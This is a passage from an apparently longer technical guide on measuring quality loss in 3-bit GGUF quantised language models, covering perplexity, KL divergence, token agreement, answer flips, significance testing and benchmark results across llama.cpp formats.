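One standard way to solve this is to add a penalty μ for each unit of space. The program chooses the format with the lowest Eᵢ + μSᵢ for each tensor, and repeats this with a larger μ until the file is small enough. Suppose two tensors each take 100 MB in Q3_K and would each take 31 MB more in Q4_K. If Q4_K lowers the damage by 6 units for the first tensor and 2 for the second, a file with 31 MB to spare should store the first tensor in Q4_K.

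Estimating the damage is harder because later layers may amplify an error from one tensor and suppress an equally large error from another. The squared errors that guide rounding within a tensor are therefore not directly comparable between tensors. Errors also interact, because rounding one layer changes the activations that reach the next. Interfaze's *Qwen3.8 27B GSQ RCO GGUF* describes four builds made using a gradient-based search to estimate how sensitive the model is to each tensor. The builds are standard GGUF files that run in unmodified llama.cpp.

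Unsloth's Dynamic recipes are among the best known of this kind. From version 2.0 onwards, they can change the format of every layer, with a different combination for each model. Version 3.0, introduced in 2026 with builds of Qwen3.8-27B, revises the choice of layers and uses a new sample text aimed at coding agents, chat and multilingual use. It uses only post-training quantisation.

Unsloth reports that its new files match the original model's most probable token up to 10% more often than other publishers' files of the same size. It also compared short continuations of 300 prompts that were not in the sample text. Unsloth ran these comparisons itself, but it has published its importance matrix, which helps others check them. The advantage is largest for small files. The new method improved little on version 2.0 for larger files, and Unsloth still uses version 2.0 for those.

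It is safer to compare these files by size than by label. The UD-Q2_K_XL build of a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 9.83 GB, or about 2.9 bits per weight, which is close to the 3.06 bits of IQ3_XXS. If it does better than other publishers' "Q2" files, the reason could be the extra bits rather than the recipe. Unsloth also reports that a 3-bit build of DeepSeek V3.1 scored 75.6% on Aider Polyglot, a programming benchmark, which is higher than the scores of many full-precision models. Comparing that build with the full-precision DeepSeek V3.1 and with a standard 3-bit build of the same size would be a more useful test of the recipe.

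## Measuring how far a quantised model has moved from the original

Unsloth measures how often a quantised model picks the same next token as the original. Other publishers report perplexity, KL divergence or benchmark scores. The same quantised model can look almost unchanged by one measure and badly changed by another. Perplexity is the simplest place to start because it uses the least of a model's output.

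### Perplexity in llama.cpp

In llama.cpp, one command measures perplexity:

```
llama-perplexity -m llama-Q3_K_M.gguf -f wiki.test.raw
```

By convention, the text is the test part of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. llama.cpp's *perplexity.cpp* cuts the text into chunks of 512 tokens and clears the key-value cache before each one, so the model cannot use earlier chunks. It scores only the last 255 tokens of each chunk, so every scored token has at least 257 tokens before it. Scoring the earlier tokens as well would raise the perplexity, because the model would have to predict some of them with almost no context. Hugging Face instead recommends a sliding window, in which successive chunks overlap.

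Perplexities are comparable only when measured on the same text with the same context length, and changing the context length can alter perplexity far more than quantisation does. In *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026), increasing the context length from 16 to 1,024 tokens lowered the perplexity of several Llama and Qwen models by 57–62%.

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on the tokeniser. Suppose one model splits an eight-letter word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, while another keeps the word as one token and gives it a probability of 0.25. Both give the whole word a probability of 0.25, but their perplexities are 2 and 4. Marin's *Perplexity Gap Analysis* avoids this problem by dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes. In this example, both models score 2 bits ÷ 8 bytes = 0.25 bits per byte.

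Perplexity is also a poor guide to which of two different models is more useful. According to llama.cpp's documentation, further training typically raises a model's perplexity even when people prefer its answers.

### KL divergence from the original's saved outputs

KL divergence compares all the probabilities that the two models give at each position:

KL = (1/N) × Σₜ Σᵥ pₜ(v) × ln( pₜ(v) ÷ qₜ(v) )

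Here pₜ(v) is the probability that the original gives to token v at position t, qₜ(v) is the copy's probability for the same token, and N is the number of positions. The result is zero if the two models' probabilities match exactly and positive otherwise.

In the first section's example of a three-token text, two changes cancelled out and perplexity stayed at 4.31. The table gives the remaining probabilities, assuming a vocabulary of only three tokens, A, B and C.

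| Next token in the text | Original's probabilities for A, B, C | Copy's probabilities for A, B, C | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.45, 0.30 | 0.144 |
| B | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.131 |
| C | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.626 |

The mean KL divergence is 0.30, which is a large change. At the third position, the copy gives the correct token the same probability as the original does, so perplexity is unaffected there even though the two models would write different tokens.

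Measuring KL divergence in llama.cpp takes two runs. The first saves the original's outputs, and the second compares the copy with them:

```
llama-perplexity -m llama-bf16.gguf -f wiki.test.raw --kl-divergence-base base.kld
llama-perplexity -m llama-Q3_K_M.gguf --kl-divergence-base base.kld --kl-divergence
```

The saved file takes up 37 GiB for Llama 3 because it contains a value for every token in the vocabulary at every scored position. The program rounds these values to 16 bits to save space, so even the 16-bit model has a divergence of 0.00055 from its own saved outputs. That is negligible for a 3-bit file but not for Q8_0, which has a divergence of 0.00136. Rounding can cause larger errors in other software. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) describes a test in which about 38% of a Qwen model's probabilities were too small for a 16-bit format and became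 zero. One standard function then returned an infinite divergence for almost every token.

llama.cpp's results for Llama 3 8B also include the average change in the probability of the correct token. All the files below except Q8_0 used an importance matrix.

| File | KL divergence | Average change in the correct token's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 0.001 | −0.02 points |
| Q4_K_M | 0.028 | −0.39 points |
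| Q3_K_L | 0.073 | −0.94 points |
| Q3_K_M | 0.084 | −1.20 points |
| IQ3_M | 0.103 | −3.18 points |
| IQ3_XXS | 0.184 | −3.92 points |
| Q3_K_S | 0.200 | −5.05 points |
| Q2_K | 0.332 | −6.50 points |

At 3 bits, quantisation clearly lowers the correct token's probability more than it raises it. At 8 bits, the increases and decreases nearly balance, as they would if quantisation only added random noise. IQ3_M has a KL divergence only about a fifth higher than Q3_K_M's, but it lowers the correct token's probability by more than twice as much on average.

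An average can also hide rare but severe changes. In a Q2_K file made without an importance matrix, the correct token lost at least 87 percentage points of probability at one position in a hundred. llama.cpp therefore prints percentiles as well as averages. The changes can be concentrated at particular words, too. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that a 3-bit model made with AWQ diverged most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", where a chain of reasoning can change direction.

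Some faults do not affect KL divergence. The second command reads the text as token numbers from the saved file, so it never uses the copy's own tokeniser, and it doesn't use the chat template either. The DeepSeek-Coder builds that lacked a template could therefore have passed this test and still answered badly. A low divergence on Wikipedia text also doesn't show that a model has kept its knowledge of rare words or still refuses harmful requests.

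### Comparing divergences from different models and texts

KL divergence is most reliable for comparing copies of one model on one text. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 models. It examined pairs in which one copy changed the most probable token at least 10% more often than the other. KL divergence wrongly ranked the copy with more changes as closer to its original in 0.2% of pairs with the same model and text, but in 10.8% of pairs across different models and texts.

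Total variation was more consistent, ranking only 1.3% of the second group wrongly. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities:

TV = ½ × Σᵥ | p(v) − q(v) |

Total variation is the share of probability that would have to move from some tokens to others to turn one distribution into the other. At the third position in the example, it is 0.5. Its average over a long text was close to the share of positions where the most probable token changed, with a median ratio of 1.05.

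The number of top tokens that change falls more slowly than KL divergence. If rounding changes the model's scores by small amounts, the gap between the top two tokens changes in proportion to those amounts, while KL divergence grows with their square. A quantised copy with a quarter of another copy's KL divergence therefore still changes about half as many top tokens.

### Agreement on the most probable token

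llama.cpp also reports how often the two models have the same most probable token. For Llama 3 8B without an importance matrix, they agree at 97.7% of positions with Q8_0, 91.9% with Q4_K_M and 71.1% with Q2_K. The documentation gives no figure for a 3-bit file, but applying the square-root relationship to the 2-bit and 4-bit results suggests about 85% for Q3_K_M. Perfect agreement is not a realistic standard, because even converting the model from one 16-bit format to another changed the top token at 0.26% of positions.

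High agreement per token can still produce different replies. If two models agree on 95% of tokens, and each agreement is independent of the others, the chance that they write the same 32 tokens is

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

so about four out of five replies would differ within 32 tokens. At 99% agreement, 72% of the replies would match for that long, and at 85%, fewer than 1%.

Some prompts have many close choices and others have few, so agreement is not independent from token to token. Suppose the models agree on 99% of tokens for half the prompts and 91% for the other half. The average is still 95%, but 39% of the replies would match for 32 tokens, twice as many as in the first calculation. Measurements on Wikipedia also use text that neither model wrote. In a real conversation, each model continues from its own words, so one different token changes the context for everything after it.

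The Divergence-300 test, described in Unsloth's *Dynamic 3.0 GGUFs*, measures this more directly. Unsloth took 300 prompts from programming and mathematics benchmarks, along with long documents and prompts in non-Latin scripts. The original and each copy generated 32 tokens per prompt, always using the most probable token, and Unsloth compared the results. This avoids the assumption of independence. However, 32 tokens may cover only the opening of a long answer, and a synonym counts as a difference even if the meaning is the same.

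### Flips

Benchmarks avoid the problem of synonyms because they mark the final answer as right or wrong, but the total score can hide changes in individual answers. Suppose the original model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and the quantised model gets 5 of those wrong but 5 of the other 40 right. Both models score 60%, although 10 answers have changed between right and wrong.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, tested six 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by no more than 2 percentage points in most cases, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would have raised the number of flips on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 43%. The study did not cover 3-bit files or llama.cpp's formats.

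Gains nearly balance losses, even though a random change is more likely to spoil a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the gap averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers were easier to change. A 4-bit copy changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. At these rates, a model that started with 60 right answers out of 100 would lose 3.0 of them and change 5.3 of the wrong ones. Around a third to a half of those changed answers would become right, a gain of roughly 1.8 to 2.6.

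Flips also occur in llama.cpp's formats. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested five models at 8, 6, 4 and 2 bits. A Q4_0 copy of Teuken-7B scored 68.7% on PIQA, a test of practical common sense, compared with 68.9% for the original, but 4.84% of the answers flipped. Of the 1,838 answers, about 46 changed from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The average total variation was much higher, at 0.56, but they measured it on the first token after the prompt and scored PIQA by comparing complete answers. Much of the probability may have moved between ways of starting a reply without changing which answer the model chose.

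*One Model, Two Precisions* (Rababah et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern between 8 and 2 bits. Answers already diverged at moderate compression, while accuracy seemed unchanged.

### Testing whether a score has really fallen

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions it could have asked, so its scores are uncertain. For a score s on N questions, the standard error is

SE = √( s × (1 − s) ÷ N )

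*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems. If a model solves half of them, its score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If two models had taken separate tests of this size, their scores would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

A quantised copy and its original usually answer the same questions, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Questions that both get right or both get wrong cannot favour either model, so only the flips matter. If b answers are lost and c gained, and there is no true difference in ability, the standard error of the difference in scores is

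SE = √( b + c ) ÷ N

Suppose the original gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and the quantised copy gets 580, having lost 60 correct answers and gained 40. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.2 points, so a drop of 2 points could easily be chance. A paired comparison, which looks at how each answer changed, gives a standard error of only 1.0 point.

McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947, is based on this idea. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) proposes an exact one-sided version that treats each flip like a coin toss, with a loss and a gain equally likely if the copy is no worse than the original. The probability of at least 60 losses in 100 flips would then be 2.8%, so that many losses would be fairly good evidence of a real decline. With only ten flips, nine would have to be losses to reach the 5%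 level. A small test can therefore miss a substantial decline, and a result that is not significant does not prove that the models are equally good.

If a model samples its tokens at random, its answers vary from run to run, and averaging several answers per question reduces this noise. Wang estimates that HumanEval can detect differences of 2–4 points between typical models when pairing and averaging are combined. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also gives formulas for clustered questions, such as several about the same passage, which provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated questions.

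Pairing also makes small differences in perplexity easier to detect. The Q6_K copy of Llama 3 8B has a perplexity 0.022 higher than the original's, which is less than the standard error of each perplexity, about 0.038. When llama.cpp compares the models token by token, the standard error of the difference is only 0.0019, so the increase is clearly real.

qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* shows how this can affect a conclusion. qtum removed 64 of the 896 experts from a 1-bit build and found that perplexity rose by 0.044, with a standard error of 0.068. The page describes this as no measurable loss of quality. It gives the text, context length and number of chunks, which many publishers omit, but the error treats the two measurements as independent. A paired comparison might have detected a loss.

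### Whether a flip is a harm or only a difference

Some flips occur without any quantisation. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same 16-bit Llama-3.1-8B twice, 1.3% of the answers flipped, because small numerical differences can change which token has the highest probability. Changing the software or hardware raised this to as much as 2.8%.

The number of flips is also a poor guide to the loss in accuracy. Kübler and colleagues tested an 8-bit copy of the model that had 8.7% flips but no drop in score. Another version, with an 8-bit key-value cache, had 9.0% flips and lost 0.79 points, a clearly significant decline on more than 25,000 questions. Felicio found an even larger difference between two methods of removing weights from Gemma-3-4B. At the same KL divergence and nearly the same rate of changed tokens, one method lowered the score on a mathematics test by 33.3 points and the other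 raised it by 4.8.

Dutta and colleagues argue that flips matter even when accuracy holds, because people also use models for open-ended writing. On MT-Bench, a set of two-part conversations graded by GPT-4, most quantised copies of Llama-2-70B scored at least 5% lower than the original. One 4-bit copy, asked to list only books published after 1980, included some from 1954. But a few quantised copies of smaller models scored higher than their originals, which the researchers attributed to noise in the grading. They describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, though the change may not cause visible harm.

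The most relevant evidence for choosing a GGUF file comes from *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), which tested 28 builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B in llama.cpp. Across all the builds, a higher KL divergence went with a lower average benchmark score, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86 (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). Among builds close to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither significant. In that group, a higher KL divergence still went with more changed answers, especially for Qwen, but it did not show whether the changes were gains or losses. This result is less surprising because the researchers chose the group's boundary so that the correlation between KL divergence and benchmark score inside it was not significant. Each model's group also had only 16 or 17 builds.

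Nikolić and colleagues found boundaries at a KL divergence of 0.064 for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.94 above them. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a stricter limit of 0.01, below which the accuracy of six models held steady and above which it fell roughly in a straight line. All the 3-bit files of Llama 3 8B in the table are above these values, although limits from other models apply only loosely. KL divergence is therefore useful for narrowing down a list of 3-bit files of the same model, but choosing between two nearly intact copies requires a paired test on the intended task.

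## Benchmark scores of one 8-billion-parameter model across formats

Benchmark scores from different studies are hard to compare because the prompts and scoring rules often differ. Kurt avoided this problem by using the same software and settings to test one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in thirteen llama.cpp formats from 3 to 8 bits. The baseline was a 16-bit GGUF file (F16).

None of the quantised files used an importance matrix, so the results probably understate how well a 3-bit file made with one would do. When b4ph, a Hugging Face user, tested Qwen3-4B, a matrix lowered perplexity from 15.66 to 14.82 at 3 bits and hardly changed it at 4 bits.

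Kurt used five benchmarks:

- GSM8K has 1,319 arithmetic word problems at school level. The model sees five worked examples and then writes out its own solution.
- HellaSwag describes the start of an everyday situation and offers four continuations, only one of which makes sense.
- IFEval has 541 requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words.
- MMLU has about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 academic and professional subjects.
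- TruthfulQA tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions.

The software scores HellaSwag, MMLU and the version of TruthfulQA in the table by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers, so the model writes no text for them. All the scores are percentages, and the average weights the five benchmarks equally.

| Format | GSM8K | HellaSwag | IFEval | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Average | Perplexity |
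|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 77.63 | 72.51 | 78.93 | 63.50 | 54.79 | 69.47 | 7.32 |
| Q3_K_S | 68.31 | 71.87 | 73.89 | 59.31 | 54.08 | 65.49 | 8.96 |
| Q3_K_M | 73.16 | 73.41 | 77.19 | 62.01 | 54.56 | 68.07 | 7.96 |
| Q3_K_L | 74.07 | 73.54 | 79.14 | 62.31 | 54.84 | 68.78 | 7.81 |
| Q4_K_S | 77.33 | 72.79 | 80.26 | 62.06 | 53.40 | 69.17 | 7.62 |
| Q4_K_M | 77.41 | 72.35 | 79.06 | 62.43 | 54.49 | 69.15 | 7.56 |
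| Q5_0 | 79.08 | 72.63 | 80.14 | 63.18 | 54.57 | 69.92 | 7.43 |
| Q8_0 | 77.48 | 72.52 | 78.79 | 63.43 | 54.81 | 69.41 | 7.33 |

Of the three 3-bit files, Q3_K_S lost 9.3 points on GSM8K, Q3_K_M lost 4.5 and Q3_K_L lost 3.6, while the two 4-bit K-quants lost almost nothing. Instruction following fell by 5 points in Q3_K_S but not at all in Q3_K_L. HellaSwag scores stayed within about a point of the original model's. The 3-bit files use 3.6, 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight respectively, which explains part of the improvement from S to L.

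### Which differences exceed chance

The original's GSM8K score has a standard error of

√(0.7763 × 0.2237 ÷ 1,319) = 0.0115

or about 1.1 points. For the difference between the original and a 3-bit file, the standard error is about 1.7 points if the two scores are independent, so a difference has to reach roughly 3.3 points to be significant at the 5% level. The losses in Q3_K_S and Q3_K_M clearly pass this limit, and the loss in Q3_K_L just does. The 0.9-point difference between Q3_K_M and Q3_K_L could easily be chance. A paired test could detect smaller differences, but it requires the answers to individual questions, and Kurt reports only totals.

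MMLU has ten times as many questions, so differences of about 1.1 points are significant. All three 3-bit files lost more than that, with Q3_K_S down 4.2 points, Q3_K_M 1.5 and Q3_K_L 1.2. The 4-bit Q4_K_S lost 1.4 points, so Q3_K_M and Q3_K_L did about as well on this benchmark. The loss in Q3_K_S was uneven across subjects, at 6.5 points in the humanities and only 0.4 in science and mathematics. Q3_K_S fell by about two standard errors on IFEval, and none of the changes in TruthfulQA is significant.

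Some quantised files scored higher than the original. Q5_0 gained 1.45 points on GSM8K, but that is less than one standard error of the difference, and Kurt warns against reading much into such gains. Similar gains are common in other tests. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, every GGUF build of the 32-billion-parameter model matched or exceeded the original's average over seven benchmarks. Those builds ranged from Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M, so none were 3-bit.

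Q3_K_L's apparent gain on HellaSwag depends on the scoring method. It scores 1.0 point above the original in the table, where scores are adjusted for the length of each continuation, but 0.1 points below without that adjustment.

Three of the 5-bit formats have the same perplexity, 7.43, but score 79.08, 78.47 and 75.66 on GSM8K. Kurt concludes that perplexity alone cannot predict task scores. That is probably right, but these three scores are weak evidence for it because the largest gap between them is only about two standard errors.

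A much clearer change appears in a second way of scoring GSM8K. The scores in the table come from a lenient program that looks for the final number in the model's text. Kurt also reports strict scores, which count an answer only if the model writes it in the expected format:

| Format | Lenient score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| F16 | 77.63 | 24.64 |
| Q3_K_S | 68.31 | 22.14 |
| Q3_K_M | 73.16 | 9.86 |
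| Q3_K_L | 74.07 | 10.54 |
| Q4_K_M | 77.41 | 14.48 |
| Q5_0 | 79.08 | 37.68 |

The standard errors of the strict scores are at most 1.3 points, so most of these changes are far too large to be chance. They do not rise or fall steadily with the number of bits. Quantisation changed how the model presents its answers even where its arithmetic was unaffected. Software that expects a fixed answer format could fail more often with Q3_K_M than with Q3_K_S, although Q3_K_M solves more of the problems.

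### Why problems with several steps can lose more

A GSM8K solution usually takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them tends to spoil the final answer. If a problem has k steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a correct answer is pᵏ. With five steps, the scores of the original and Q3_K_S correspond to

0.951⁵ ≈ 0.78

0.927⁵ ≈ 0.68

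A 2.4-point drop in the accuracy of each step is therefore enough to explain a drop of more than 9 points in the score. With twenty steps, the same two per-step accuracies would give scores of 37% and 22%, so the quantised model would solve 40% fewer problems than the original. A multiple-choice question involves only one comparison between the listed answers, and rounding matters only if it changes which answer ranks highest.

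Guessing also makes multiple-choice losses look smaller. Random guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so the original model's 63.5% is 38.5 points above chance. Q3_K_S lost 4.2 of those 38.5 points, or 11%. On GSM8K, where a guess is almost never right, it lost 9.3 of 77.6 points, or 12%. Allowing for guessing removes most of the difference between the two benchmarks for this file. For Q3_K_M, the losses are 4% on MMLU and 6% on GSM8K. HellaSwag also has four options, but Q3_K_S lost only about 1% of the score above chance there, so guessing doesn't explain why the HellaSwag score is stable.

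The step calculation is a simplification, because steps differ in difficulty and a model can sometimes correct its own mistakes. Tests of other quantisation methods give some evidence for the general pattern. *Quantization Meets Reasoning* (2025) tested models compressed with AWQ and GPTQ on MATH, a set of competition problems. The losses were larger in subjects that need long symbolic calculations, such as intermediate algebra and precalculus, than in those that rely more on recall or simple arithmetic. However, the subjects with longer calculations may also be harder in other ways.

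### Results for Qwen3-8B

Llama-3.1-8B is an older model that writes fairly short solutions, while many newer models reason at length before they answer. Two papers tested one of these newer models, Qwen3-8B, in Q3_K_M. *GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026) used a build from Unsloth as the starting point for its quantisation method, and *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) used a published 3-bit build as a reference for its 2-bit models. Unsloth often calibrates its builds, but neither paper examines how much calibration contributed to these scores.

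| Benchmark | 16-bit original | Q3_K_M | Change | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.0 | 71.0 | −2.0 | Sukthanker and Cameron |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 86.5 | −1.4 | Sukthanker and Cameron |
| MATH-500 | 96.9 | 95.8 | −1.1 | Sukthanker and Cameron |
| AIME | 71.2 | 64.1 | −7.1 | Sukthanker and Cameron |
| MMLU-Pro | 72.4 | 70.2 | −2.2 | Dadgarnia and colleagues |
| GPQA Diamond | 58.4 | 54.7 | −3.7 | Dadgarnia and colleagues |
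| AIME 2025 | 64.7 | 56.7 | −8.0 | Dadgarnia and colleagues |

MATH-500 contains 500 problems from MATH, and AIME is a harder mathematics competition for school students. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

This model lost less on GSM8K than on MMLU, so the contrast in Kurt's results does not hold for it. The number of steps alone cannot explain the losses either, because Qwen3-8B can write thousands of tokens for a MATH-500 problem but lost only 1.1 points on that benchmark. The original model solves almost all of the MATH-500 problems, so it probably has some room for error on most of them. The 3-bit file lost 7 to 8 points on AIME problems, which also need long solutions but are closer to the limit of what the model can do. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so 8 points equals 2.4 problems.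 The similar loss in the other paper makes chance a less likely explanation, although the two sets of problems probably overlap.

Dadgarnia and colleagues found that the 3-bit copy also generated 9–13% more tokens than the original on their three benchmarks. The longer output cancels part of the speed gained from the smaller file.

Short multiple-choice tests can miss large losses in reasoning. Sukthanker and Cameron compared several 2-bit versions of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B made with variations of their method. The versions averaged between 53.7% and 54.8% on seven tests that do not require written solutions, but scored between 28.4% and 43.0% on MATH-500. Differences this large may be specific to 2 bits, but they are a reason to be careful with the averages in Kurt's table, where three of the five benchmarks need no written answer.

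### Speed on a server without a graphics card

Kurt measured speed on the same 96-core server that quantised the files. The prompt had 512 tokens and the reply 128.

| Format | File size | Generation, tokens per second | Prompt reading, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 16.06 GB | 2.83 | 79.57 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.66 GB | 9.91 | 57.39 |
| Q3_K_M | 4.01 GB | 6.52 | 68.86 |
| Q3_K_L | 4.31 GB | 7.93 | 58.34 |
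| Q4_0 | 4.65 GB | 4.36 | 97.35 |
| Q4_K_S | 4.68 GB | 4.65 | 92.52 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.91 GB | 5.12 | 87.70 |
| Q5_0 | 5.59 GB | 6.66 | 61.44 |
| Q8_0 | 8.53 GB | 5.03 | 71.42 |

Q3_K_S generated text 3.5 times as fast as the F16 original, but all three 3-bit files processed the prompt more slowly than F16. The prompt and reply together would take about 52 seconds with F16, 31 with Q4_K_M and 22 with Q3_K_S.

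Generation speed varied irregularly with file size. Q3_K_L generated text faster than the smaller Q3_K_M, and Q8_0 was faster than Q4_K_S, a file little more than half its size. File size multiplied by speed ranges from 20 GB per second for Q4_0 to 45 for F16, but would be the same for every format if memory bandwidth were the only limit on generation.

Much of this irregularity follows the share of weights stored as Q4_0 or Q4_K. Files made mostly of these two formats read prompts fastest but were among the slowest to generate text. Q3_K_M stores about 30% of its weights as Q4_K, and its speeds lie between those of the 4-bit files and those of Q3_K_S and Q3_K_L, which contain no Q4_K. One possible cause is that llama.cpp can rearrange weights in these formats when it loads them, which speeds up calculations on many tokens at once. Kurt did not test this explanation, and the formats could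 rank differently by speed on a home computer.

### Average score against file size

Kurt also plots the loss in average score against the reduction in file size, and looks for formats that no other format beats on both. Five of the thirteen qualify:

| Format | Reduction in file size | Relative loss in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Q5_0 | 65.2% | −0.65% (a gain) |
| Q4_K_S | 70.8% | 0.43% |
| Q3_K_L | 73.1% | 0.99% |
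| Q3_K_M | 75.0% | 2.02% |
| Q3_K_S | 77.2% | 5.73% |

This method excludes Q6_K and Q8_0 because Q5_0 is smaller and has a higher average. But Q5_0 leads them by only 0.7 and 0.5 points, and the standard error of a difference between two averages is about 0.8 points. Both larger files also have lower perplexity than Q5_0. The method also excludes Q4_K_M, because the smaller Q4_K_S leads it by 0.02 points. The curve is therefore unreliable for choosing between formats with nearly equal scores.

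The differences between the smaller formats are more reliable. Going from Q3_K_S to Q3_K_M adds 0.35 GB and raises the average by 2.6 points, well beyond what chance would explain. Going from Q3_K_M to Q3_K_L adds 0.30 GB but only 0.7 points, and going from Q3_K_L to Q4_K_S adds 0.37 GB and 0.4 points. That last step looks more worthwhile for arithmetic, since it raises the GSM8K score by 3.3 points, although this gain is only borderline significant.

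## Which models and which abilities lose most at 3 bits

Llama-3.1-8B is mid-sized among the models people run at home. Smaller models usually lose more at 3 bits and larger ones lose less, though there are large exceptions. The loss also depends on the model's training and the task.

### Model size

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of On-Device LLMs*, tested GGUF files of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. Their results for the 14B model go no higher than 5 bits, so the table uses Q5_K as the baseline for every model. HumanEval tests programming.

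| Model | GSM8K, Q5_K | GSM8K, Q3_K | Share of score lost | HumanEval, Q5_K | HumanEval, Q3_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.08 | 89.01 | 0.1% | 69.51 | 69.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.05 | 84.46 | 1.8% | 67.68 | 63.41 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.77 | 62.62 | 20.5% | 49.39 | 46.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.14 | 46.47 | 21.4% | 34.76 | 24.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.33 | 71.95 | 7.0% | 63.41 | 61.59 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.28 | 59.89 | 8.3% | 50.61 | 47.56 |
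| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.80 | 26.91 | 22.7% | 35.98 | 26.83 |

The 14B model scored 89% on GSM8K in both formats, while the 1.5B model fell from 59.1% to 46.5%, far more than chance would explain. Size may not be the only reason for the difference, because the 14B model can probably lose some ability and still solve these problems, like Qwen3-8B on MATH-500.

The coding results point the same way but are less certain. The 1.5B model solved 17 fewer of the 164 HumanEval problems after quantisation, a drop of about two standard errors if the scores are independent.

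The table leaves out Qwen2.5-0.5B, which lost less than the 1.5B model. Many of its tensors fall back to larger formats, as they do in the 0.5B coding model, and this may explain the smaller loss. Its GSM8K scores are consistent with this, at 22.0% in Q2_K and 21.0% in Q4_0.

Qwen2.5-3B lost more than its size would suggest. Its MMLU score fell from 66.1% to 60.2%, twice the loss of the 1.5B model. The related 3B coding model failed outright in Patodiya's uncalibrated 3-bit builds. This model seems unusually sensitive to rounding, but nobody has identified the cause.

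### Amount of training

Developers often train small models on as much text as large ones, so each weight has to hold more information. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports that this makes rounding more harmful. The researchers used GPTQ rather than GGUF. They quantised checkpoints, copies saved during training, of six Pythia models with between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the damage:

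ΔL = 0.017 × D^0.525 ÷ (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

Here ΔL is the increase in the natural logarithm of perplexity, D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of weights outside the embeddings and P is the number of bits. According to the formula, doubling the amount of training text increases ΔL by 44%, while doubling the number of weights reduces it by about 15%. Going from 4 to 3 bits multiplies ΔL by 4.9, slightly more than the fourfold increase in squared rounding error.

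The formula is more useful for describing the trend than for forecasting. The researchers predicted that a 7B model would reach a ΔL of 0.5 at 3 bits after 1.2 trillion training tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion, yet llama.cpp's perplexities for that model, without an importance matrix, correspond to a ΔL of only 0.10 for Q3_K_M and 0.23 for Q3_K_S. The difference is partly because these files use more than 3 bits per weight. The prediction is also a long extrapolation, since the checkpoints were trained on at most 206 billion tokens.

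The proposed explanation is that weights change a lot between checkpoints early in training, so the model has to work despite such changes. Later, training adjusts only the third or fourth decimal place of the weights. Rounding then moves them much further than recent training did and erases these fine adjustments.

*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) disputes that the amount of training text is the main cause. It points instead to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower this rate towards the end of training. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens, the error from 4-bit GPTQ stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens while the learning rate was constant, then rose sharply as the rate fell.

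To separate the two causes, the researchers trained a 160-million-parameter model and lowered the learning rate after different amounts of text, from 12 to 100 billion tokens. The 4-bit error was about the same each time. But in a 70-million-parameter model, the error still grew somewhat with more text. The two causes may partly overlap, because a lower learning rate also makes the weights settle.

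Later stages of training also affect how much a model loses. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues quantised SmolLM3 to 3 bits after each stage and found that training on long texts had reduced the damage, training on general reasoning had greatly increased it, and instruction tuning had reduced it again. The released model, a weighted average of two checkpoints, lost less than either of them. A user therefore can't predict the loss from the number of training tokens on a model card.

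### Using a rare word and defining it

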